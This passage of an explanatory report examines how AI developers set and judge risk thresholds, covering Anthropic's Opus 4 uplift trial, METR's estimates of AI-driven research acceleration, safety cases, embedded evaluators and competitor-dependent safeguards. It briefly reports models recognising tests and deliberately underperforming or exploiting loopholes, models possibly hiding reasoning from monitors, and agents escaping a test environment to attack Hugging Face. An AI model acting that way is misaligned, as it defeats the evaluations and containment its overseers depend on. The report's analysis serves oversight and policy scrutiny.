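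A safety margin allows for improvements made after the test. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, a model had to be far enough below the threshold that it would probably stay there unless widely available techniques improved surprisingly quickly. The company admitted that these gains were very hard to estimate. If a model was only just below a threshold, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training until the stronger safeguards were in place.

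The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive made the final decision. Before a release, they had to share the decision, the evidence and any feedback with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but the policy didn't require anyone outside the company to agree.

### Claude Opus 4

Claude Opus 4, released on 22 May 2025, was the first model to which Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards. The company did so because of concerns about biological weapons. One of the main pieces of evidence was an uplift trial described in the system card, the technical document Anthropic published with the model.

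Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use the internet. Other groups could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Each group had only about eight to ten people, and graders from the consulting firm Deloitte scored the plans against a list of key steps. The control group averaged about 25%, the group with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 about 42%, and the group with Opus 4 about 63%. The uplift from Opus 4 was therefore:

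63 ÷ 25 ≈ 2.5

Anthropic had derived two cut-offs from a simplified estimate of expected harm. It considered the risk acceptable if uplift was no more than 2.8 times, and significantly higher if uplift was at least 5 times. Opus 4 was below the lower cut-off, but not by enough to be conclusive. If the control group had averaged 20% instead of 25%, the same Opus 4 score would have meant an uplift of about 3.2 times. With so few people in each group, one or two unusually good or bad plans could have made that difference.

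Another problem with the scale was that this comparison could never have reached the upper cut-off. With the control group at 25%, even perfect plans from everyone using Opus 4 would have produced an uplift of only 4. The score for a written plan is also an uncertain guide to whether the plan would work. A plan that gets most steps right may still fail because of one mistake, while a small gain in the score could matter a great deal if it fixes the step where amateurs normally fail.

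Anthropic concluded that it could no longer clearly rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, as it had done for earlier models, but it didn't conclude that the model had crossed it. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, was blunter when he spoke to TIME about someone trying to make a virus like COVID or a more dangerous flu, saying that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible" (quoted in Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*).

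The ASL-3 safeguards covered misuse and theft. To prevent misuse, Anthropic used classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that appear to involve help with weapons. Under the 2025 policy, red-teaming had to show that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently, and the company had to fix any breach quickly. To prevent theft, it added controls such as a limit on how fast data can leave its secure systems. Because model weights are so large, copying them out under this limit would take a long time. Anthropic expected this standard of security to occupy roughly 5–10% of its employees.

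Anthropic announced no delay to the launch. The safeguards took effect the same day, so the determination changed the conditions of the release but apparently not its date.

Anthropic also had to decide whether Opus 4 needed the next level of safeguards, ASL-4, and it announced that it had ruled this out. The tests could have been inconclusive for the lower threshold and clear for the higher one, because the higher one concerned substantial help to state weapons programmes rather than to people with a basic science background. In 2023 the company had promised to define ASL-4, including the tests that would give warning of it, by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete pointed out that the 2025 policy briefly described the higher threshold but didn't include those tests. The required safeguards were also left to a future update, so if Anthropic had been unable to rule out ASL-4, it would have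 had to provide protections it hadn't yet specified.

### When models outgrow the tests

Anthropic originally ruled out its two research thresholds by testing whether a model could independently complete a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. A model that could not do so surely could not replace a researcher. This method worked only while models failed the tasks. By April 2026, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that would take a human programmer 12 hours about half the time.

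Researchers call a test saturated when models do so well on it that it no longer distinguishes between them. Opus 4.6 had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, and METR's estimate ranged from 5 to 66 hours. A model at the bottom of that range might be a useful assistant for an afternoon, while one at the top could work alone for more than a week. In a later METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

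Anthropic's old tests were close to useless for showing that a threshold had not been crossed, so the company needed other evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes what Anthropic relied on in its first Risk Report, in February 2026: internal research tests, monitoring for signs of faster progress, and a survey of how staff used the models. Most of this evidence was not public. METR had access to some of it, but concluded in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). It objected that too few people had taken the survey, the questions were too coarse, and the framing could have influenced the answers. Earlier METR research had found that people struggle to judge how much AI speeds up their own work. METR also argued that AI could speed up research substantially long before it could do a researcher's whole job, so evidence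 against full automation didn't settle whether the threshold had been crossed.

Bengio and colleagues reported in 2026 that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests. If a model recognises a test for dangerous abilities and deliberately does badly, the developer may wrongly conclude that it is below the threshold. Exploiting a loophole usually causes the opposite mistake, because the model gets credit for a task it hasn't really done. Testers can read transcripts to look for cheating and retrain a model to bring out abilities it may be hiding, but neither method is certain to work.

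Anthropic acknowledged in its July 2026 policy that AI may increasingly have "the ability to detect and manipulate testing". It recommended especially high standards of evidence once models do much of the research behind risk assessments, since a model could then interfere with the evidence about itself. A low score therefore supports a "not crossed" finding only if there is also evidence that the model did not deliberately underperform.

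### Has Anthropic doubled its rate of progress?

One part of Anthropic's current research threshold is based on how quickly its models are improving, rather than on whether a model can do a researcher's job. In the public version of its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026).

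METR then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. Its staff did the work of about two and a half full-time employees, held about fifteen interviews, and examined data on computing power, unreleased models and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work.

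METR's main conclusion, which thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

The measurement behind this used AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. METR found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had reported 1.7 in its system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher because it included new models that Anthropic hadn't released. People outside the company could not have reproduced METR's figure.

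Other reasonable choices produced figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny reported that METR offered two explanations for this lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or its models might be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

The table compares METR's findings with each condition of the "double the rate of progress" threshold.

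| Condition | METR's evidence | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic observes or expects a doubled rate | About 1.9 times on AECI, plausibly 1.3 to 3 overall | Borderline as an observation, easier as an expectation |
| The doubling is in aggregate capabilities | Scores on well-specified tasks | Only in part |
| The rate is double both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate without significant help from AI | A comparison with March 2024 to October 2025 | Unclear |
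| Automation plausibly explains much of it | AI probably accounts for about 80% of the acceleration | Yes |
| The trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration | No major bottleneck in sight for 12 months, with low confidence | Probably |

"Well-specified" tasks are ones that a computer or another language model can grade. Much of the work people want from AI is messier. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR warned the acceleration might not extend to this work. Anthropic's threshold refers to aggregate capabilities but doesn't specify how much weight messy work should have.

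The baseline is just as important. METR acknowledged that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, as Infobae reported. If Anthropic had once sustained a rate 10% faster than METR's baseline without much help from AI, the increase would be about 1.7 times instead of 1.9. The condition about the expected rate could be stricter still. Suppose AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration and the contributions simply add up. Progress is now 0.9 above the old rate, of which AI contributed 0.72. Without AI, the company would therefore be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate, and the comparison becomes:

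1.9 ÷ 1.18 ≈ 1.6

This calculation is rough, and METR considered the 80% figure very uncertain. But the calculation does show that progress can be almost twice as fast as last year even when AI itself has sped it up by much less than a factor of two.

There is better evidence that AI explains much of the change. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not responsible, although it thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025. Staff estimated in informal polls that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, but METR gave these polls very little weight. Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing for himself, calculated that coding tools alone had more than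 doubled each researcher's effective output. His colleagues disagreed about the assumptions, and more output per researcher doesn't bring an equal increase in progress.

METR's findings did not suggest that Anthropic had met the other condition, replacing its whole research staff, because models were still mainly assisting people rather than doing research alone.

METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted from the public version most of the evidence METR found most informative. Even people who had seen that evidence were unsure how to interpret it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Both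 reasons may be sincere, but readers are left with a published estimate near 2, wide uncertainty, and METR's judgement about the redacted evidence.

METR also reviewed Anthropic's August finding in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but judged it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. In a statement that thezvi quotes, Ajeya Cotra of METR said that after reading METR's acceleration report and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, she thought the company had already crossed it.

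Anthropic's private version of the August report was less definite than the public one. Its central estimate was just below 2, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Brinsa reports that METR used the private figures to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 on one leading indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

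In November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. This is consistent with METR's results, since a future rate of 2 is easy to expect when the observed rate is 1.9 and there is no obvious obstacle ahead. But the announcement also makes the August finding harder to understand, because the central estimate was just below 2 and AI use was increasing, so Anthropic could have expected a doubling then too.

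### Which mistakes would suit the company

The developer affects the answer at each stage by choosing which tasks represent the danger, which models to include, what baseline to use and how much uncertainty to tolerate. Outside testers may contribute evidence without being asked whether the model has crossed the threshold. METR's September tests of Opus 5.5 looked for dramatic acceleration, but METR said they were not meant to verify compliance with any particular Anthropic threshold. Anthropic could also review and edit the summary. The people who decide also have other responsibilities. McCandlish is both Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and a co-founder, NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

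When a company tests whether its model could help someone build weapons, missing a dangerous ability is more convenient for the company than raising a false alarm. If it misses the ability, it avoids building filters, turning away legitimate biologists whose questions look suspicious, and moving staff into security. After a false alarm, it has to do all of this with no benefit to safety. A team under pressure to launch could miss the ability without meaning to weaken the test or hide anything, if it stopped looking for better prompts once the scores were reassuring.

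Anthropic's conduct over Opus 4 is evidence against this suspicion. The uplift was below the company's lower cut-off, so it could have cited that number to release the model under the old safeguards, but it adopted stronger ones. These were a fairly small burden, however, because the filters covered a narrow set of topics and the company announced no delay. Uncertainty about ASL-4 might have delayed the release, so that decision would have been a harder test, and there Anthropic found that it could rule the danger out.

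Precautionary findings also have a commercial use. A developer that "cannot rule out" an ability can release the model with safeguards without calling it dangerous or paying for a larger trial that might show it is. This is still much better than releasing the model without safeguards, but it reveals less about whether the company would accept a finding that cost it a lot of money.

For research automation, it is harder to tell which mistake would benefit the developer. The judgment "not yet by a factor of 2" postponed the point at which Anthropic's plans for stronger security and monitoring would apply. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public August report "overall understates the level of acceleration". By November, though, the company was about to sell shares and might have gained from telling investors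 that its models were speeding up their own development. It also had legal reasons not to omit an important fact from a securities filing. The November announcement is therefore weaker evidence of restraint than it would have been without a planned share sale.

Developers could make mistakes in their own favor easier to detect by publishing their tests and cut-offs before they have the results. Outsiders can argue about the Opus 4 result because Anthropic gave numerical cut-offs for the uplift trial. In its current policy, Anthropic says it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. The research threshold now applies "if we determine" that its conditions are met, so an estimate of 1.9 with an upper limit of 2.8 doesn't trigger it automatically. Under the 2025 rule, Anthropic had to rule the danger out, and the same estimate would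 have counted as a failure to do so.

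## Safety cases and risk reports

A safety case is a way for a developer to justify using or selling a model that may be capable of serious harm. It has four parts: a claim that the system is acceptably safe, an argument for the claim, the evidence behind the argument, and the setting in which the claim is supposed to hold. The setting matters because a case for a model that runs behind filters on the developer's servers doesn't cover a stolen copy.

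British regulators developed safety cases for industries where accidents are rare but catastrophic. The operator has to find the dangers in its plant and explain how it controls them, because it knows the plant better than an inspector with a checklist does. After a fire at the Windscale nuclear site in 1957, Britain began licensing nuclear operators, who came to justify the safety of each plant in writing. In 1988, explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people, and the public inquiry recommended that offshore operators make a safety case rather than simply follow detailed rules. Railway companies had to write safety cases from 1994, and military aviation adopted them too.

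AI developers have adopted safety cases without the engineering knowledge that supports them in other industries. An engineer can calculate the pressure at which a pipe will burst, but nobody can work out everything a model will do from its weights. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI described safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

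### Inability, control and trust

The simplest argument in a safety case is inability, meaning that the model couldn't do the harm even if someone asked it to and no safeguards stopped it. If a model fails basic biology questions, the developer needs little more than the test results to show this. The argument eventually fails as models improve, and Anthropic could no longer rely on it for Claude Opus 4.

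In a control argument, the developer accepts that the model may be capable of harm and relies on safeguards such as filters, monitoring, restricted access and isolation from the internet. These safeguards have to work even if a user or the model itself tries to get past them.

A trustworthiness argument is that the model's own tendencies would keep it from causing the harm, even if it had the ability and the opportunity. This is the hardest argument to support, because a model that recognises tests could behave just as well in them as a trustworthy model.

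Developers combine these arguments, and the mix changes as models improve. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic expects that a case that a model is unlikely to sabotage its developer's work may at first rest mostly on the model's limited abilities. Later, the case would probably need restrictions on what the model can reach, monitoring of what it does, and evidence that it has no tendency to deceive. OpenAI changes the mix as a model moves towards release. During training, it relies heavily on isolation and monitoring. A model in ordinary use needs more access, so OpenAI then has to depend more on the model's alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend.

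Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, is now examining a mixed argument of this kind at OpenAI. As the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes the project, Apollo will assess four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive to undermine their developers.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
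- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The claim about internal use depends on the one about monitors, because a clean record is weak evidence if monitors would have missed an attempt. The claim about monitors depends on how OpenAI trained the model. If training penalised suspicious reasoning, the model might learn to leave it out of its written reasoning and misbehave anyway. OpenAI therefore recommends hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from the automated graders used in training, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

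### An example with a biological threshold

Suppose a company's new model can explain the steps at which amateurs trying to make a known biological weapon usually fail. The company can no longer argue that the model is too weak to be dangerous. It wants to sell access through its own website, with filters on every request and reply.

The top claim in a company's safety case might follow the standard Anthropic recommends to the industry: using the product or stealing its weights will not make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The company could support this with three smaller claims.

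| Supporting claim | Evidence | What could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The safeguards block dangerous help in ordinary use | The filters catch nearly all of a large set of test requests written by biologists | Real attackers may word their requests differently |
| Attackers cannot get around the safeguards reliably or for long | Red teams and paid outside testers find no lasting jailbreak, and staff quickly fix the weaknesses they do find | Real attackers may have more time or better ideas |
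| The likely thieves cannot steal the weights | Security tests, limits on staff access, and controls on outgoing data | An employee might help, or a more capable thief might try |

All three claims have to hold. If the company is 95% confident in the first, 90% in the second and 98% in the third, and its doubts are independent, its confidence in the whole argument is:

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.98 ≈ 0.84

The argument has a 16% chance of being wrong somewhere, even though each part looked fairly strong. An error wouldn't necessarily lead to an attack, since the attacker would still have to do the laboratory work.

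The claim about jailbreaks is the weakest, because other people are actively trying to make it false. Suppose the red team makes 300 independent attempts and none succeeds. Statisticians have a rule of thumb for this situation, which puts the highest success rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, at about:

3 ÷ 300 = 1%

If real attackers made 1,000 attempts of similar quality, as many as ten might succeed. One could be enough, because people can share a jailbreak that works on many questions. The company therefore also needs evidence about how quickly it would notice and repair a breach.

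The argument also has to change with the setting. If the company exempts trusted users from its filters, as Anthropic does, its evidence about the filters doesn't apply to those users, so it needs another claim about how it vets them.

### What the developers require

Google requires a safety case once a model reaches a Critical Capability Level. The safety case supplements a broader assessment of the risk that remains with safeguards in place. In that assessment, Google can consider how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model, how often people have attempted similar misuse, and what competitors' models already offer. For weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, Google has to find the remaining risk acceptable only before external release. For automated AI research, it also has to do so before high-risk internal use. Google can continue training the model without first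 finding the risk acceptable.

Anthropic's early policies listed the controls that each AI Safety Level required, so an employee could check whether the company had them. Anthropic now considers such lists "overly rigid" for future models and recommends that developers make a "strong argument" about the harm each group of attackers, or the models themselves, could cause. It suggests measures that a developer would probably need, but allows others.

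Anthropic presents its own arguments in its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Each report must describe the threats, test results, safeguards and remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic must also track and report any noteworthy departure from the safeguards it described. This gives the reports some of the force of the old lists, although Anthropic chooses what to describe.

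Anthropic doesn't publish a Risk Report with every release, but when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it publishes a separate analysis. For a model used only inside the company, it has 30 days to publish one after determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks from sabotage or automated research. Staff could therefore use such a model for weeks before the public learned about the risk.

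OpenAI's September guidelines apply earlier, to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it receives. OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its 2025 framework required safeguards during development only for models at the Critical level.

卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, that OpenAI wants the documentation to cover how the team discourages bad behaviour in training, isolates the model and monitors it. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the training run should pause automatically. OpenAI also wants a plan ready to pause every affected run if someone discovers a problem, such as a new security flaw, that could invalidate the safety case.

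These guidelines didn't cover use of the finished model. In November OpenAI announced that a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before external release. It acknowledged that its new requirements, including safety cases, slow its releases. However, a safety review could involve much less than the full argument required for a safety case.

### Who judges the argument

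British nuclear operators need permission from an outside regulator, which can reject their safety case. AI developers write their own safety cases and decide whether to accept them. At Google, "the appropriate governance function" decides, but outsiders can't tell from that phrase who that is.

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The September guidelines add stronger checks for training. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the training run. In its November post, OpenAI was less definite about its safety reviews, saying only that its determinations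 "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group.

At Anthropic, staff experts draft the Risk Report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether to approve it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust join that decision only when marginal risk plays a major role in it. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report. They may be best placed to notice an omission, and the policy lets them report suspected breaches anonymously.

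Anthropic has to obtain a full external review of a risk report only when the report covers a "highly capable" model and is so heavily redacted that a reader of the public version couldn't meaningfully assess its conclusions. A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the company's threshold for automated research. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the trust decides whether the redactions are that extensive. The trust can also request a review at other times.

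Anthropic's November announcement about the research threshold doesn't clearly trigger this rule, because the announcement was about future models and the rule applies to a report covering a model that has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic could resolve this by having its next report reviewed anyway.

Under the policy, reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and should have reasons to be candid, and the trust must approve the choice of reviewers. They see the report with almost no redactions and can publish their criticisms, including of what Anthropic has withheld from the public. However, they receive the report around the same time as the board, after the chief executive has approved it, and have 30 days to comment. A critical review might embarrass the company but would normally arrive too late to affect the decision. Anthropic hopes eventually to have reviews finished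 before the board considers the report.

Anthropic began inviting reviewers before this rule existed. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company shared redacted and unredacted drafts of its argument that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. METR later criticised the research section of the February 2026 Risk Report, which is evidence that a reviewer can publish an unfavourable verdict.

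The February report also showed a gap in the redaction rules. METR found no specific redactions in the research section on which Anthropic wanted comment, although much of the evidence was private. If Anthropic summarises a private staff survey in a few sentences, it hasn't redacted anything, but outsiders still can't check the result.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with employee-like access. Sam Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first such arrangement, with METR. Anthropic wrote that it wanted evaluators to understand its systems as well as the company does.

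Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors have, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

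Anthropic gives other evaluators fewer rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in a middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo will study deception, while METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. The evaluators receive internal material such as unreleased models, source code and training data, but only what each evaluation needs. thezvi welcomed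 the agreements and thought the partners credible, but argued that this access fell short of Altman's pledge.

Apollo's team of six will work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. More unusually, Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an employee told Apollo that monitoring had failed for a weekend. If OpenAI declined to confirm this and Apollo found no record of the failure, Apollo couldn't report it. It could only disclose that OpenAI had declined and explain how that limited its conclusions.

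These terms came out of a dispute over how much control developers should have over what reviewers publish. Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control because they feared leaks of trade secrets, though a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had become more open. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and that they be open about redactions and limits on access.

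METR's November assessment of research speed at Anthropic was an early test of how much evaluators could publish. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, but METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk. METR also listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and noted that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing something sensitive. The public therefore saw METR's conclusions without much of the evidence behind them. METR's staff had seen that evidence, which makes the conclusions more credible than Anthropic's word alone, but nobody outside could check their reasoning.

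The companies' worry about leaks has some basis. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in the year. The more secrets an evaluator holds, the more attractive it becomes to thieves. This risk is a better reason to require strong security at evaluators than to let developers choose what the public sees.

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reported that Anthropic compared its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. The access may be similar, but Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, who can criticise a model but can't block it, whereas banks don't choose their examiners and bank regulators can order changes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei has since proposed that legislation include embedded evaluators.

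### How a safety case can mislead

People who write safety cases usually want to conclude that the system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Engineers had recently completed a safety case for the fleet. The official review, led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for thirty years, treated the safety case largely as paperwork, and missed the dangers that led to the fire.

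An AI team that has spent months on a model faces a similar temptation, and a launch date adds to the pressure. OpenAI's dissenting report addresses this, and Anthropic promises to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk as well as the case for safety. Both are useful, but a veto helps only if someone is willing to use it, and a dissenter who works for the same company may have to challenge people who influence their career.

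Vague standards make the temptation harder to resist. British safety regulators treat a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of death as roughly the most that an industrial activity should impose on a member of the public. Neither Anthropic's "strong argument" nor Google's "acceptable" risk has a comparable definition. Google acknowledges that its assessments often involve some subjective judgement, and it balances safety against innovation. Two honest reviewers could therefore disagree about the same case, and a company in a hurry could lower its standard without admitting or even noticing it.

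Those who favour flexible arguments say that fixed rules go out of date, and Anthropic's early policy provides examples. It specified how much computing power to spend on drawing out a model's best performance, and required testing every three months. Anthropic later dropped the computing requirement because new research can make such methods obsolete, and relaxed the schedule because teams were spending their time running tests rather than improving them.

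In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on isolation alone to contain highly capable models. A company could have had the same accident even if it had met every requirement on a checklist that included an "isolated test environment".

This is a good argument against relying on a list alone, but a weaker one for having no list, because some controls stay useful for years and outsiders can easily check whether a company has them. Developers could commit to a short list of minimum controls and also argue that those controls, together with any others they have added, are enough.

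### Does the cost favour large developers?

A rule requiring every developer to write a safety case could burden smaller companies more, because the work takes specialist staff and much of it is the same however many customers a model has. If a thorough case cost $10 million, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of its revenue on it, while a company with $100 million would spend 10%.

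Most small developers wouldn't need a thorough safety case. If their models are well below the thresholds, they can argue that the models lack the dangerous capabilities, perhaps with a few standard tests as evidence. Anthropic suggests that a developer could use one analysis for a category of models, and that whoever decides which companies must provide one should try to spare smaller companies. The requirement would be hardest on a newcomer that has just built a frontier model and doesn't yet have a large safety staff. But that company will already have spent heavily on computing power, so the safety case may add fairly little to its costs.

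Outside evaluations give a rough idea of how much work is involved. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic took roughly half a person-year, and Apollo's project at OpenAI could take up to two person-years if all six people work on it full-time for four months. A frontier developer can easily afford this. Finding qualified evaluators may be harder, since METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and a newcomer might have to wait.

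Safeguards probably cost much more than writing a safety case about them. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that safety monitoring would increase OpenAI's use of computing power during development by 20%, and concluded that this would raise the barrier to entry. It gave no data on smaller companies. A 20% increase grows with the size of the project, so it doesn't favour large developers as a fixed cost does, though a company short of money may still struggle to pay for it.

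No developer seems to have published what a safety case or Risk Report costs to produce, so the evidence that these documents give large companies an advantage is mostly arithmetic. Anthropic and OpenAI could improve that evidence by publishing how many staff hours each document takes.

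## Commitments that depend on what competitors do

A developer loses more business by adopting a safeguard when its competitors don't, because some customers will leave for a cheaper or less restricted model. The safeguard may also reduce risk less, since some of the risk moves with those customers to the competitor's model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have clauses in their frameworks that tie their safeguards to what competitors do. Depending on the clause, a company may have to match a safer competitor or may be allowed to relax its safeguards because a competitor is careless.

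### The clauses

| Clause | When it applies | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: in the lead | It has or will imminently have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delays until it can strongly argue that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic: careful competitors | It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Matches or exceeds their overall protection, and delays until it can |
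| Anthropic: a better safeguard elsewhere | A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Makes a significant effort to match it, but doesn't necessarily delay |
| Anthropic: marginal risk | It considers the industry's risk high and justifies going ahead partly by comparison with others | Publishes the comparison; the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve if it plays a major role |
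| OpenAI: marginal risk | It rigorously confirms that another developer has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | May adjust its own requirements in that area, under conditions |
| Google: security | Another company's public model is equally capable and less well protected | May use weaker security than it recommends |

Both of Anthropic's promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those past its automated-research threshold. One of the promises applies only while Anthropic is in the lead. Amodei has said that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If a competitor were three months behind and Anthropic needed six months to make its safety argument, that promise could lapse before the argument was finished.

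The promise to match careful competitors depends on evidence about all of them, so one secretive developer could keep it from applying. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario it is in.

The blogger thezvi pointed out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the scenarios don't cover a situation where Anthropic has no significant lead and a strong competitor has worse safety measures. thezvi considered this the most likely situation, and Anthropic has not promised to delay in it. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it could still pause in cases the scenarios don't cover, and it now writes that it would "strongly consider" doing so.

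In that situation Anthropic would probably use its marginal-risk procedure. It would have to publish what it knows about competitors' models and safeguards, how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it sees in continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. It also promises to admit when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk already posed by other developers. Because the board and the trust vote only if the comparison plays "a major role", a chief executive who wants to avoid a vote has a reason to describe the role as minor.

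OpenAI sets itself stricter conditions. It may adjust its safeguards only if doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, if it publicly acknowledges the change, and if it stays more protective than the other developer and shares information to back this up. However, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group considers the risk from other companies' models when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient for an ordinary release. OpenAI doesn't attach the same conditions to that judgement, so a careless competitor could influence a release without OpenAI announcing it.

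Google's exception concerns model theft. The same reasoning would be weaker for misuse, because a filter on Google's service can still stop a customer who doesn't know how to run a stolen model.

### How Anthropic's commitment to pause ended

Anthropic's commitment to pause always had an exception. The 2023 version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, made the exception much broader. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. If it did, it would also invest significantly in persuading the US government to act.

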